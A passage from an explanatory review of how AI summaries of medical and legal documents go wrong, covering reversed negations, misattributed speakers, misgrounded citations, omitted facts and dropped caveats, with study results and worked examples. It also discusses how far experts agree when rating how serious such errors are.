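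Reversing "not liable" can also do more harm in one direction than the other. Suppose a contract makes a shipping company not liable for delays, but the summary states that it is liable. The customer may decide against insurance and bear a large loss if a shipment is late. If the summary makes the opposite mistake, the customer may buy insurance it doesn't need.

But a changed word isn't always serious. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test that uses altered contracts, has reviewers mark a contradiction only when it is direct and serious, for example when the change removes a core legal obligation. They ignore minor softening and answer "no" if in doubt. A reversed "shall not" would normally count, but reversing a statement in the background section, such as "The parties have not worked together before", might not, because the change probably affects nobody's rights.

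### Are negation errors the worst?

The tests of negation in medical text have produced very different results, partly because they set different tasks.

*Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that checks claims against radiology reports. Jev classified all 22 simple negations correctly but failed on a double negative that few radiologists would write, "There is no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion". The researchers constructed these sentences. Even if they were typical of real reports, 22 correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 13% on simple negations.

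In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, correctly answered 56.3% of questions about narrative clinical guidelines, but only 31.6% of those where the correct answer was "No". One guideline stated that dry needling, a treatment similar to acupuncture, "provides no added benefit" for patients who were already having physical therapy for neck pain. The model answered "Yes" when asked whether it provided additional benefit. Some of the gap may come from a general tendency to answer "Yes" rather than from misreading negation.

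The study of error correction in medical notes also found that models occasionally reversed phrases such as "no evidence of". *NSIDDx* (2026) found 26 cases in which a diagnostic system had turned a denied symptom or an unremarkable history into positive evidence. The system recorded a patient who had denied coughing up blood as coughing up blood, and it changed denied pain to insensitivity to pain, a rare disorder. These errors occurred when the system matched phrases to a standard list of medical terms. A summarizer doesn't need to match phrases this way, but software that reads its summaries might.

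Counts of negation errors in actual notes also conflict. These errors made up 29% of hallucinations in the Tortus audit and none in the Kyoto audit. Fox and colleagues' searches produced 24 confirmed findings for reversed statements, 37 for wrong doses and measurements, and 28 for the wrong person or source.

Frequency is only part of the question. Fox and colleagues are unusual in having rated the importance of several kinds of error on the same scale. They grouped similar findings together, and these groups are the most relevant here:

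| Group of findings | Findings | Consultations | Rated highly important |
|---|---|---|---|
| False denials of swelling or redness | 16 | 4 | 44% |
| Distorted diabetes test results | 21 | 4 | 29% |
| Illness assigned to the wrong relative | 18 | 1 | 22% |
| Vague times turned into calendar dates | 44 | 17 | 5% |
| Doctor's stated diagnosis missing from the note | 53 | 22 | 98% |

In one false denial, the doctor found swelling and redness in a patient's knees, but the note recorded that the patient had neither. These negation errors scored higher than the wrong test results and family histories, but far below the missing diagnoses. They came from only four consultations, several findings could describe the same error, and AI reviewers did the rating, so this is very weak evidence for any ranking.

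Negation errors may be especially hard to notice. A mistaken "denies chest pain" reads like a normal phrase in a note, whereas a tenfold overdose looks strange to anyone who knows the drug. The severity of a negation error depends on what it reverses, and readers are more likely to notice it if something else in the document conflicts with it.

### The wrong speaker or patient

Misattributions in a visit note can begin before the summarizer receives any text, when scribe software works out who said what, a step called diarization. If the software attributes the patient's words to the doctor, a complaint can become a medical finding, as *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) points out. For example, if it attributes a patient's guess that "it's probably just a pulled muscle" to the doctor, a colleague reading the note may take it for a diagnosis and stop looking for a blood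 clot.

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) estimates that a 15% diarization error rate in a 20-minute assessment would mean about three misattributed statements. That estimate is doubtful because the error rate measures time, and 15% of 20 minutes is three minutes, long enough for far more than three statements. But the rate also includes missed speech and noise mistaken for speech, so some of the three minutes wouldn't involve the wrong speaker.

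Even when every speaker is correctly labelled, a summarizer has to turn "I" and "you" into "the patient" and "the doctor". Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, studied this step in 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote of conversations between people and AI assistants. About 24% of the summaries either confused the speakers or put the conversation in the wrong order. Nearly 21% presented something a speaker had said as an established fact. These were written chats with only two clearly labelled participants, so a consultation with a patient, a spouse and a nurse could be harder to summarize accurately.

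In Dai and colleagues' analysis of comments from doctors who use scribes, 37 of the 390 safety-related comments (9.5%) concerned misattribution or mistaken identity, including confusion between the histories of patients and their carers. Doctors also said that scribes had trouble recognising speakers when several people attended a visit. This could be a particular risk for children and people with dementia, because someone else often speaks for them. If a father mentions his own blood thinner during his daughter's appointment, the scribe could add it to her medication list, where it would be dangerous.

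Family history errors are usually less urgent, but they can affect decisions for years. A daughter whose record wrongly lists her mother's breast cancer as her own could have trouble getting insurance or have unnecessary follow-up scans. One scribe in Fox and colleagues' audit recorded a maternal grandmother's cancer as the mother's. Doctors generally give more weight to cancer in a parent than in a grandparent when deciding whether someone needs earlier screening, so this error could change the decision.

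### The wrong party or judge

In a deposition, the lawyer's questions often contain the facts the lawyer wants the witness to confirm. "You knew the brakes were faulty, didn't you?" is not evidence that the witness knew. If a summary credits the lawyer's words to the witness, it turns an accusation into an admission, and a client might settle a case it could have won. Writing "the brakes were faulty" instead of "the witness said that the brakes were faulty" is what Ramnath and colleagues call viewpoint distortion, which they consider acceptable when little is at stake but a problem in more serious settings.

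Confusing the parties to a contract can have the same effect as reversing a negation. If a lease makes the landlord responsible for the roof and the summary names the tenant, the tenant may pay for repairs that are the landlord's responsibility. The error is easy to miss because the summary still includes the correct duty and both parties. *LexAgentHallu* includes confusion of parties as a separate error type, but it tests agents that answer legal questions, so it can't show how often this error occurs in summaries.

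Judgments contain many statements that the court doesn't endorse. A judge may spend pages setting out the losing side's argument, and a dissent explains why one judge thinks the majority is wrong. A model that presents a paragraph from a dissent as the holding gives the reader a rule that the court rejected.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested legal research tools in spring 2024 and found several related errors in Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

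| The tool's answer | What the judgment shows |
|---|---|
| Alaska's Supreme Court opposed damages for emotional harm after a misdiagnosis unless there was physical injury | The trial court had ruled this way, and the Supreme Court reversed it |
| A court recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the game *Second Life* | The court was describing what the game's owner had announced |
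| A federal appeals court found a sentencing law unconstitutional | The defendant had argued this, and the court rejected the argument |
| A federal appeals court held that using the interest on clients' pooled funds for charity was automatically a "taking" of property | Three judges had held this, but a larger group of the court's judges overruled them |

The Alaska and sentencing examples show that a misattribution can reverse a ruling as reported. The tool credited a real statement from a real case to a court that had rejected it. Counting these answers as both misattributions and reversals would show how the errors arose and how badly they could mislead a lawyer.

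### When a real source doesn't support the claim

Magesh and colleagues call an answer misgrounded if it cites a source for an important claim but misinterprets the source or uses one that doesn't apply. For example, a tool might correctly state that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A lawyer who copied that citation into a brief would have no authority for the claim.

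The researchers argue that citing real but unsuitable sources may be more dangerous than inventing a case, because it is harder to detect. A lawyer has to read the cited case, work out what the court decided and check whether that decision still applies. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described an earlier ruling on car searches as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* had overturned that ruling, but a lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

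Across more than 200 questions, the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or misgrounded answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Those rates include every kind of false statement, and the products have changed since 2024. The tools also search large databases, and some of their errors began with a poor search, which can't happen when a lawyer gives a model one judgment to summarize. A model can confuse the court with a litigant in either task.

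Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, broaden this point into an argument about what should count as a legal hallucination. They say a claim has "legal warrant" only if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the case, is still current and has the legal status that the answer gives it. Even a real, highly relevant dissent doesn't warrant a statement about what the law is.

In the main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A "yes" could cite a real rule that gives 30 days, but the next part of that rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A person who asked on day 40 might therefore abandon an appeal they still had nearly three weeks to file, while one who asked in the first week would only have to hurry.

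Taranukhin and Shwartz would check only consequential claims, meaning those that could plausibly change what the user does, such as whether to appeal or seek professional help. This test is close to materiality and to the idea of a decision threshold. They class claims about deadlines, detention, immigration status and the loss of housing as high risk.

Their evidence is a small demonstration. They wrote 18 answers to six questions by hand and examined 42 pairs of claims and sources. They deliberately included answers that cited real, relevant sources for claims that went too far. The exercise therefore shows that an answer can pass a citation check but fail a check of whether its sources justify its claims, though it can't show how often AI systems make such errors. They also accept that summaries may need less detailed checks than advice about deadlines. That seems reasonable for a summary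 that a lawyer reads beside the judgment, but less so for one that the lawyer uses instead of it.

### How the three types compare

No study has compared the harm from all three types of error across both fields, so the severity and detectability entries in this table are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Error | Field | Typical severity | Detectability | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
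| Wrong number | Medicine | From none to fatal; highest for doses and for results that change treatment | High for absurd values, low for plausible ones | Moderate: note audits, doctors' comments and tests of related tasks |
| Wrong number | Law | High for absolute deadlines; for money, often in proportion to the sum | Low without the source | Weak: no error rates for summaries |
| Reversed negation | Medicine | High if it hides an allergy or an important symptom, otherwise often low | Low unless something else in the note conflicts with it | Moderate that it happens, weak on how often and how much harm it does |
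| Reversed negation | Law | High if it reverses a ruling or turns a prohibition into a permission | Low for a reader without the contract or judgment | Weak: mostly individual examples |
| Misattribution | Medicine | Usually moderate; high if the patient acquires someone else's drug or diagnosis | Fair for the doctor who was present, low for later readers | Weak: few confirmed cases and a small share of doctors' comments |
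| Misattribution | Law | High if it changes who owes a duty or what the court decided | Low, because the source and the quotation may both be real | Moderate for research tools in 2024, weak for summaries |

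## How harmful are omissions and dropped caveats?

An omission is harder to catch than a wrong number or a reversed negation because the summary contains nothing for a careful reader to compare with the source. A summary can leave out a whole fact, keep a fact but drop the caveat that limits it, or contain only true facts that together give the wrong impression. The examples in this table are invented.

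| What is lost | Source | Summary | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole fact | A scan for kidney stones also showed a 9 mm spot on the lung that needs another scan in three months | Mentions only the kidney stones | Nobody orders the second scan, and a cancer grows |
| A caveat | "Restart apixaban on 3 May if the bleeding has stopped" | "Restart apixaban on 3 May" | A patient who is still bleeding takes a blood thinner |
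| The balance of the facts | A man of 34 with chest pain lifts weights and runs marathons, but used cocaine last night and has a father who had a heart attack at 38 | Mentions only the weights and the marathons | The doctor diagnoses a strained muscle |

Much of the danger in the summary of the man with chest pain comes from the facts it keeps, although it also omits whole facts. If it had left out his weightlifting and marathons too, the doctor would have known almost nothing about him and would probably have asked more questions.

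### Whole facts left out

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026) collected 147 sets of written comments from ten physicians on AI summaries of patients' records. Most of the feedback was positive. When the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations, and the researchers suggest that omissions may be the larger threat.

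Like the scribe ratings from Davis, these comments probably understate omissions, and they don't show which errors were most dangerous. One of the hallucinations changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of the aortic valve to "severe". Doctors usually monitor moderate narrowing but often replace the valve when the narrowing is severe and causes symptoms.

In 2023, Schumacher and colleagues proposed a way to measure the importance of a missing fact without asking doctors for their opinions. Their method, MED-OMIT, uses a language model to split a conversation between a doctor and a patient into separate facts and find the ones that a summary omits. It then estimates how much each fact affects the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. In simplified form, the importance of a fact *f* is

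$$I(f) = d\big(D(F),\ D(F \text{ without } f)\big)$$

where *F* is the full set of facts, *D* is the list of diagnoses that follows from them, and *d* measures how much the two lists differ.

Suppose a woman has a painful, swollen calf after an 11-hour flight, takes a contraceptive pill and owns a cat. Leaving the cat out of the summary doesn't change the list of possible diagnoses. If the summary omits only the flight, a blood clot probably stays on the list, because the swelling and pill also point to one. But if it omits the swelling, the flight and the pill, the clot may disappear from the list. Adding up the importance of each fact separately would understate the harm of losing all three. MED-OMIT also groups facts by whether they support or count against a diagnosis, which makes it easier to see when most of the evidence for a condition is missing.

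The method replaces doctors' opinions with a model's output, so it still depends on a judgment of what matters. It also covers only diagnosis. A penicillin allergy doesn't change the diagnosis of a patient with pneumonia, so this measure gives it almost no weight, although leaving it out could kill the patient. A version for treatment would measure whether the missing fact changes the prescription. A legal version would measure whether the missing fact changes the likely result of the case, which is close to the strict materiality test for evidence that prosecutors withhold.

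### The Stanford radiology study

Many caveats are single words, so researchers can test whether summaries preserve them by changing one word in the source and checking whether the summary changes too. A Stanford team did this in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, published in November 2026. The team collected 13,801 CT and MRI reports and built a dictionary of 247 terms, each with alternatives that would change a report's meaning. A radiologist checked the dictionary, which includes 63 descriptors such as "mild", 57 disease names and 47 anatomical terms, but only nine terms that express certainty.

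The team then altered 300 of the reports in five ways. Three versions had up to one, four or 16 substituted terms, and two had one or more whole points removed. Six models wrote patient-friendly summaries of the original and altered reports, using both a detailed prompt and a one-sentence prompt. This produced 18,000 pairs of summaries (300 × 5 × 6 × 2). GPT-5, the AI judge, listed the differences it found within each pair. The team counted a substituted term as missed if it wasn't on the list.

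GPT-5-mini had the best overall scores, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Type of term | Missed by GPT-5-mini | Missed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 23.7% (248 of 1,048) | 26.6% (279) |
| Certainty | 22.3% (85 of 382) | 19.6% (75) |
| Descriptors | 21.2% (331 of 1,558) | 23.6% (367) |
| Disease | 8.1% (102 of 1,256) | 11.7% (147) |

Both models reflected changes to the name of a disease much more reliably than changes to how severe or certain it was. One of the worst results was for "suspicious", which GPT-5-mini missed in 24 of 46 cases and Claude in 27. The team classed "suspicious" as a descriptor, so these misses aren't part of the 22.3% for certainty. With only 46 cases, GPT-5-mini's true miss rate for the word could be from about 38% to 66%. The word matters to patients because someone who reads about "a spot" on their lung instead of "a suspicious spot" may not go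 back for another scan.

### What a missed substitution shows

In this study, the team changed "mild" lymph node enlargement in a radiologist's report to "marked", and Claude's summary said only "enlarged". The summary isn't false, because the nodes are enlarged either way, but it loses a distinction that the report makes. A patient who read only the summary couldn't tell which word the radiologist had used.

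Plain-language rewriting also removes modifiers on purpose. If a report describes a small amount of fluid at the base of the left lung and the summary says "a little fluid around your left lung", losing "base" will rarely matter to the patient. Some of the anatomy misses are probably like this. The miss rates count these the same as a lost "suspicious", so 22.3% is not the share of summaries with a harmful error.

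The counting method could also overcount or undercount misses. A program matched the judge's list to the substituted terms, allowing only for plurals and similar endings, so it could count a miss when the judge had described the change in other words. But the judge's instructions referred to the actual substitutions, so the judge might have listed a change that the summary didn't reflect.

When points were removed from the source, GPT-5-mini's summaries fully reflected the removal in 87–90% of cases, compared with 39–40% for substituted terms. This isn't evidence that models rarely leave out whole findings, because the model never saw the removed points and could pass by not mentioning them. The substitution test was also harder, since a summary might have to reflect as many as 16 changes.

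### Doubt that turns into fact

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether models preserve certainty by having them paraphrase 800 single sentences from chest X-ray reports or simplify them for patients. At least half the sentences contained a word or phrase that expresses certainty or doubt, such as "suggests". GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the original or the rewritten sentence sounded more certain, without being told which was which.

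In one case, a report gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. A paraphrase by Qwen3 8B, a small open model, presented the disease as the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might treat the patient for a disease they don't have.

The five main models changed the level of certainty in 24–38% of the paraphrases and 13–27% of the versions for patients. Four of them raised it more often than they lowered it. Larger models weren't consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the level of certainty in 27% of paraphrases and GPT-5.4 in 19%. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate, 11%, but it also judged the outputs. An older scoring program ranked the three GPT models in the same order, which makes it less likely that the low rate came from GPT-5.4-mini's bias towards its own output.

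The rates were much lower in longer texts. When models rewrote the whole findings section of a report, only 2–5% of sentences became more or less certain. Many sentences in a full report may express no doubt that a model could remove, and the team scored these rewrites with a different method that it had not fully validated. Even a low rate can affect many patients, because at 3% per sentence, about one in four ten-sentence reports would contain at least one change, if the changes are independent.

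The changes can also accumulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. That could matter in hospitals, where a discharge summary may draw on AI-written visit notes and later become the source for another summary. A "possible stroke" might be recorded as a "stroke" by the time the patient sees a new doctor.

These rates count small and large shifts in certainty equally. Changing "may be pneumonia" to "is probably pneumonia" counts as much as changing it to "is pneumonia", though only the second change is likely to stop a doctor from looking for another cause.

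### Overgeneralised summaries of medical research

Doctors also use AI to summarize studies, whose important caveats are often who took part, what dose they received and for how long. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion: dropping the limits on whom or what it covers, changing a past-tense result into a present-tense claim, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

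One trial found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in these patients. The summary omits the doses, the 26-week period and the body mass index result, and it adds a claim about safety that wasn't in the original conclusion. A doctor who relied on it might expect the drug to help a patient lose weight, or assume that the trial had shown long-term safety.

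Of the ten models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised most often, in 26–73% of cases depending on the model and prompt. Claude models did so least often, in no more than 20% of cases. For 100 medical articles, the researchers also compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. If 30% of the expert summaries contained one, for example, that odds ratio would mean about 68% of the AI summaries did, which is slightly more than twice the share.

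As in the Stanford study, the count combines harmless and harmful changes. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" more premature heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The present tense makes the claim broader, but would harm few patients. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't grade the errors by severity or judge whether other evidence justified the broader claims.

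Their work also shows that these errors are hard to prevent with instructions. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. DeepSeek's rate of overgeneralisation rose from 26% to 67%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. Belem and colleagues had more success with specific instructions. When they told models to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 51% to 40%. They didn't test these instructions on medical text.

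The two studies even had different results for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At the lowest temperature, Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalised conclusions, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty.

Belem and colleagues' work is also the closest to a repeat of the 2025 study with newer models. They had five models summarize, paraphrase or simplify 500 academic abstracts. Between 15% and 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because a claim can become more certain without applying to more people.

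Whether a dropped caveat misleads anyone also depends on the reader. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed unqualified research conclusions, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", to 192 laypeople and 240 experts. On a five-point scale of how many people the conclusions applied to, laypeople's ratings were 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than those of psychologists and biomedical researchers. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave even higher ratings than the laypeople.

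The researchers also asked which wording would best report an effective treatment. Only 6% of the human participants chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment", compared with 52% of ChatGPT-5's responses. A patient reading a summary that leaves out the qualifications often can't fill them in the way a specialist might.

### Lost conditions in law

Many legal sentences grant a right in the main clause and limit it in a later clause. The legal audits described earlier didn't count dropped caveats separately, so the examples in this table are hypothetical.

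| Source | Summary | What the reader gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The lease renews for five years unless the tenant gives notice by 30 June | The lease renews for five years | The tenant doesn't know it can leave and misses the date |
| The seller will deliver on 1 March, subject to getting an export licence | The seller will deliver on 1 March | The buyer promises the goods to its own customers, but may have no claim if the government refuses the licence |
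| The court refuses to dismiss a claim that a carmaker hid a fault | The court found that the carmaker hid a fault | Nobody has proved anything yet, because US courts assume at this stage that the claimant's factual allegations are true |
| A text message was valid notice because this employee had agreed to receive notices that way | A text message is valid notice | An employer sends texts to staff who never agreed to them |

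The summary in the carmaker example omits the procedural posture, the stage the case had reached. The summary in the text-message example turns a narrow holding, one that depends on particular facts, into a general rule. These caveats may be harder for a model to keep than an "unless" clause, because the procedural stage can appear on page 2 of a judgment and the result on page 30.

### A liability cap without its exception

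A carve-out is an exception to a general rule in a contract. Suppose a software company charges a clinic $200,000 a year, and the contract includes this clause:

> The supplier's total liability will not exceed the fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for losses caused by a breach of patient data.

The AI summary reads "The supplier's liability is limited to 12 months' fees." For a loss *L* and a cap *C*, this understates what the supplier owes for a data breach by

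$$\max(0,\ L - C)$$

and is correct for every other kind of loss.

| Event | Clinic's loss | Supplier owes under the contract | Supplier owes according to the summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | $500,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Small data breach | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| Large data breach | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $200,000 | $2,800,000 |

The missing exception makes no difference in the first two events but costs someone $2.8 million in the last. Who bears that cost depends on who relied on the summary. If the supplier's manager relied on it, the supplier may have signed without enough insurance. If the clinic's manager did, the clinic might accept $200,000 for a loss of $3 million.

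If a large breach has a 1% chance of happening each year, the supplier has overlooked an expected cost of $28,000 a year, or 14% of its fees.

Whether a reader notices an omission also depends on their experience. Contracts often exclude data breaches from a liability cap, so an experienced commercial lawyer would probably wonder why the summary mentions no exceptions and read the clause, while a manager who has never negotiated a cap would have no reason to check.

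### True facts that favour one side

A summary can mislead through its choice of facts even if it keeps every caveat. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer studied this in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), using 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private law. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarized each decision four times: as a judge, as a lawyer for each side (in criminal cases, the prosecutor and the defence), and with no role. Two other models then checked which of the decision's facts and legal arguments appeared in each summary.

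The summaries for defence lawyers and private lawyers included fewer of the facts than the neutral ones, even though they weren't shorter. In criminal cases, o1's defence summaries averaged 670 words, compared with 337 for its summaries with no role.

The evidence that the models chose facts to suit their role is weaker. The defence summaries included a larger share of the favourable facts than of the unfavourable ones, but only by 1.2 or 4.1 percentage points, depending on which model classified the facts. The gap was larger in the summaries with no role, at 4.7 or 4.8 points. The choice of legal arguments differed more between roles. All the criminal summaries included a smaller share of the arguments that helped the defence than of those that hurt it, by about 3 points in the defence summaries and 10 in the prosecutors'.

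Three annotators with Swiss legal training saw a much bigger difference when they read summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. They judged that all of o1's defence summaries favoured the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that order, emphasis and tone can slant a summary in ways that counting the included facts barely detects.

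Some of the slant comes from the prompts, which told the models summarising for defence and private lawyers to present the arguments that supported their client and rebut the other side's. An advocate would want that, but such a summary is dangerous when a reader thinks it is neutral. A defence lawyer deciding whether a client should plead guilty needs to know how strong the prosecution's case is, and a summary written for the defence may make it look weak. Cho and colleagues warn that a model could infer the user's role from earlier conversations and slant its summaries without being asked, but they didn't test this.

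### Are omissions the greater danger?

Omissions may well do more harm in total than hallucinations. Major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 3.4 to one in the Tortus audit, and *First, do NOHARM*, a test of medical advice, also found that most errors were omissions. Omissions are probably harder to notice too. To illustrate with invented percentages, if readers missed 90% of major omissions but only 60% of major hallucinations, the Tortus ratio would rise to about five to one among unnoticed errors. However, the Kyoto audit found the opposite balance between omissions and hallucinations.

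A summary that leaves out less is usually longer, and a busy reader may overlook the one line that matters. Suppose a short summary includes a critical finding 80% of the time, and the doctor takes in 95% of what it contains. The finding then reaches the doctor 76% of the time. Suppose a long summary includes the finding 98% of the time. If the doctor takes in 70% of the contents, the finding reaches them 69% of the time, which is worse than with the short summary. If the doctor takes in 80%, it reaches them 78% of the time, which is better. Judging which length is safer therefore requires measuring how much people read as well as counting omissions.

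Some evidence suggests that clinicians don't always prefer more detailed summaries. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, reviewers found the AI summaries more complete but more cluttered, and the AI summary had the higher overall rating in only 25 of 70 cases. One reason for those higher ratings was that the AI summary hadn't omitted important information, and one of the clinicians' summaries had a significant omission. Longer summaries also leave more room for false statements. One AI summary in the study said that a doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse, when the actual reason was that the patient had tolerated the lower dose. The summary would have been shorter and correct if it had reported only the increase.

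Length is a much weaker reason for dropping a caveat than for dropping a whole fact. Keeping "possible" before "pneumonia" adds one word, and the summary of the liability cap needed only "except for data breaches". Omitting those words barely shortens the summary and could make it far more dangerous.

When a summary leaves out a whole fact, it can sometimes point the reader to it. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that how much information a summary removes matters less than whether the reader can recover it. They are writing about AI tools for scientific literature, but the idea also applies in hospitals. "The scan also showed a lung finding, see report" is only nine words long and would probably have saved the patient with kidney stones. Such a pointer works only if the doctor opens the report and the model recognises that the finding deserves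 a mention. The models in *TriBench-Ko* did little better than guessing at spotting important omissions in legal summaries.

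## Do experts and AI judges agree on which errors are serious?

Deciding which omissions matter is hard for doctors and lawyers too. If one doctor calls a missing fact major and another calls it minor, its severity weight depends on which of them graded it.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of errors to which two reviewers give the same label. Some of that agreement is luck, especially when nearly every error gets the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

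$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In this invented example, two doctors grade 100 errors from each of two sets of summaries.

| | Many serious errors | Few serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors choose "major" | 45 | 1 |
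| Both choose "minor" | 45 | 89 |
| Only the first chooses "major" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second chooses "major" | 5 | 5 |
| **Percent agreement** | **90%** | **90%** |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 88.7% |
| **Kappa** | **0.80** | **0.11** |

In the second set, each doctor called only six errors major, so they would agree on most of the minor ones even if they labelled at random. The low kappa points to a real problem, because the two doctors agreed on only one of the 11 errors that either of them called major.

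Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa work similarly for more than two reviewers. Under a common convention, 0.41–0.60 is moderate and 0.61–0.80 is substantial, so the Geneva reviewers' "moderate-to-substantial" agreement on failure modes would be between about 0.4 and 0.8.

### Experts' verdicts on disputed errors

In *Beyond Majority Vote* (September 2026), Cecil and Freedman studied how experts label errors in chatbot answers, which is a different task from labeling errors in summaries. They collected 541 answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers marked factual errors in each section of an answer, and GPT-5 searched for errors they had missed. The team then selected 834 sections, nearly all of which had caused disagreement among the readers or between a reader and GPT-5. Medical experts judged these sections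 from their own knowledge, and fact-checkers judged them using published evidence.

An error was major if it "would hinder the patient's actions or understanding" and minor if it was "too minor to matter". This definition of a major error is broader than the Tortus audit's, because a patient can misunderstand something without any change in treatment.

| First verdict | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
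|---|---|---|
| Major error | 35% | 33% |
| Minor error | 30% | 14% |
| No error | 22% | 18% |
| Can't tell without research | 12% | 35% |

Fact-checkers and medical experts rated about the same share of sections as major. But when they saw an error straight away, fact-checkers called it major 70% of the time and medical experts 54%. This may be because fact-checkers want to look up small discrepancies that a doctor would dismiss as minor. After doing research, the fact-checkers recorded only whether there was an error, so it's unclear whether the research changed how serious they thought it was.

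When the medical experts first saw no error or wanted to do research, they gave a second severity verdict after reading the earlier readers' comments. About two-thirds of the verdicts that had needed research became "major". The experts were told to assume that the comments were correct, so this share may be too high.

On a first reading, a typical reader found only 21% of the errors in the reference set that included the medical experts' verdicts. Medical professionals found 12% and AI researchers found 37%, perhaps because only the researchers and students had to look up a source. Cecil and Freedman don't give a separate miss rate for major errors. But every error in the pool had been missed by at least one reader or by GPT-5, so the 35% in the table shows that many of the missed errors were serious.

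Two medical experts judged the same section in 114 cases. They agreed on whether it contained an error 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05. The "no error" label was rare in this pool, and both experts chose it for the same section only twice.

### Why reviewers disagree

Suppose a visit note leaves out that the patient stopped taking blood pressure tablets two weeks ago. Two doctors could disagree about whether this is an error, if one thinks the fact is irrelevant. They could disagree about whether the next doctor would ask about the tablets or prescribe a higher dose. They could also disagree about how badly the higher dose would harm the patient, who might feel briefly dizzy or might fall and break a hip.

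If two doctors agreed 90% of the time on the first question, 70% on the second and 80% on the third, they would agree on all three only about half the time.

Agreement seems to fall when annotators judge consequences rather than facts. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems make step-by-step decisions about patients, and three annotators with clinical backgrounds rated each of 1,372 decisions. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.63 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, 0.28 on whether a decision was clinically valid and 0.23 on how much harm it could do. These were decisions about tests and treatment rather than errors in summaries, but rating the harm of either requires annotators to imagine the consequences.

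*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) provides some evidence on whether reviewers agree about how serious an error is. The researchers planted errors in medical text, so the 12 reviewers didn't have to decide whether an error existed. Pairs of reviewers still agreed on only 69.2% of the planted errors, and they were particularly divided over whether the subtler ones would change the patient's management.

Some disagreement comes from careless rating. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) excluded one physician's ratings after the physician called 87.8% of answers unsafe in one set and 5.8% in another. The physician gave almost identical reasons for 79 of 90 answers.

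### Specialty, setting and jurisdiction

Two reviewers can disagree about how serious an error is and both be right if they have different readers in mind. A missing potassium result is less dangerous on a ward that repeats the test every morning than in a letter to a family doctor who will next see the patient in a month. Chen and colleagues had cardiologists help set the criteria for heart patients, and surgeons help set those for a group of mixed cases. They argue that each hospital's own clinicians should approve the thresholds for harm, because the thresholds reflect local practice.

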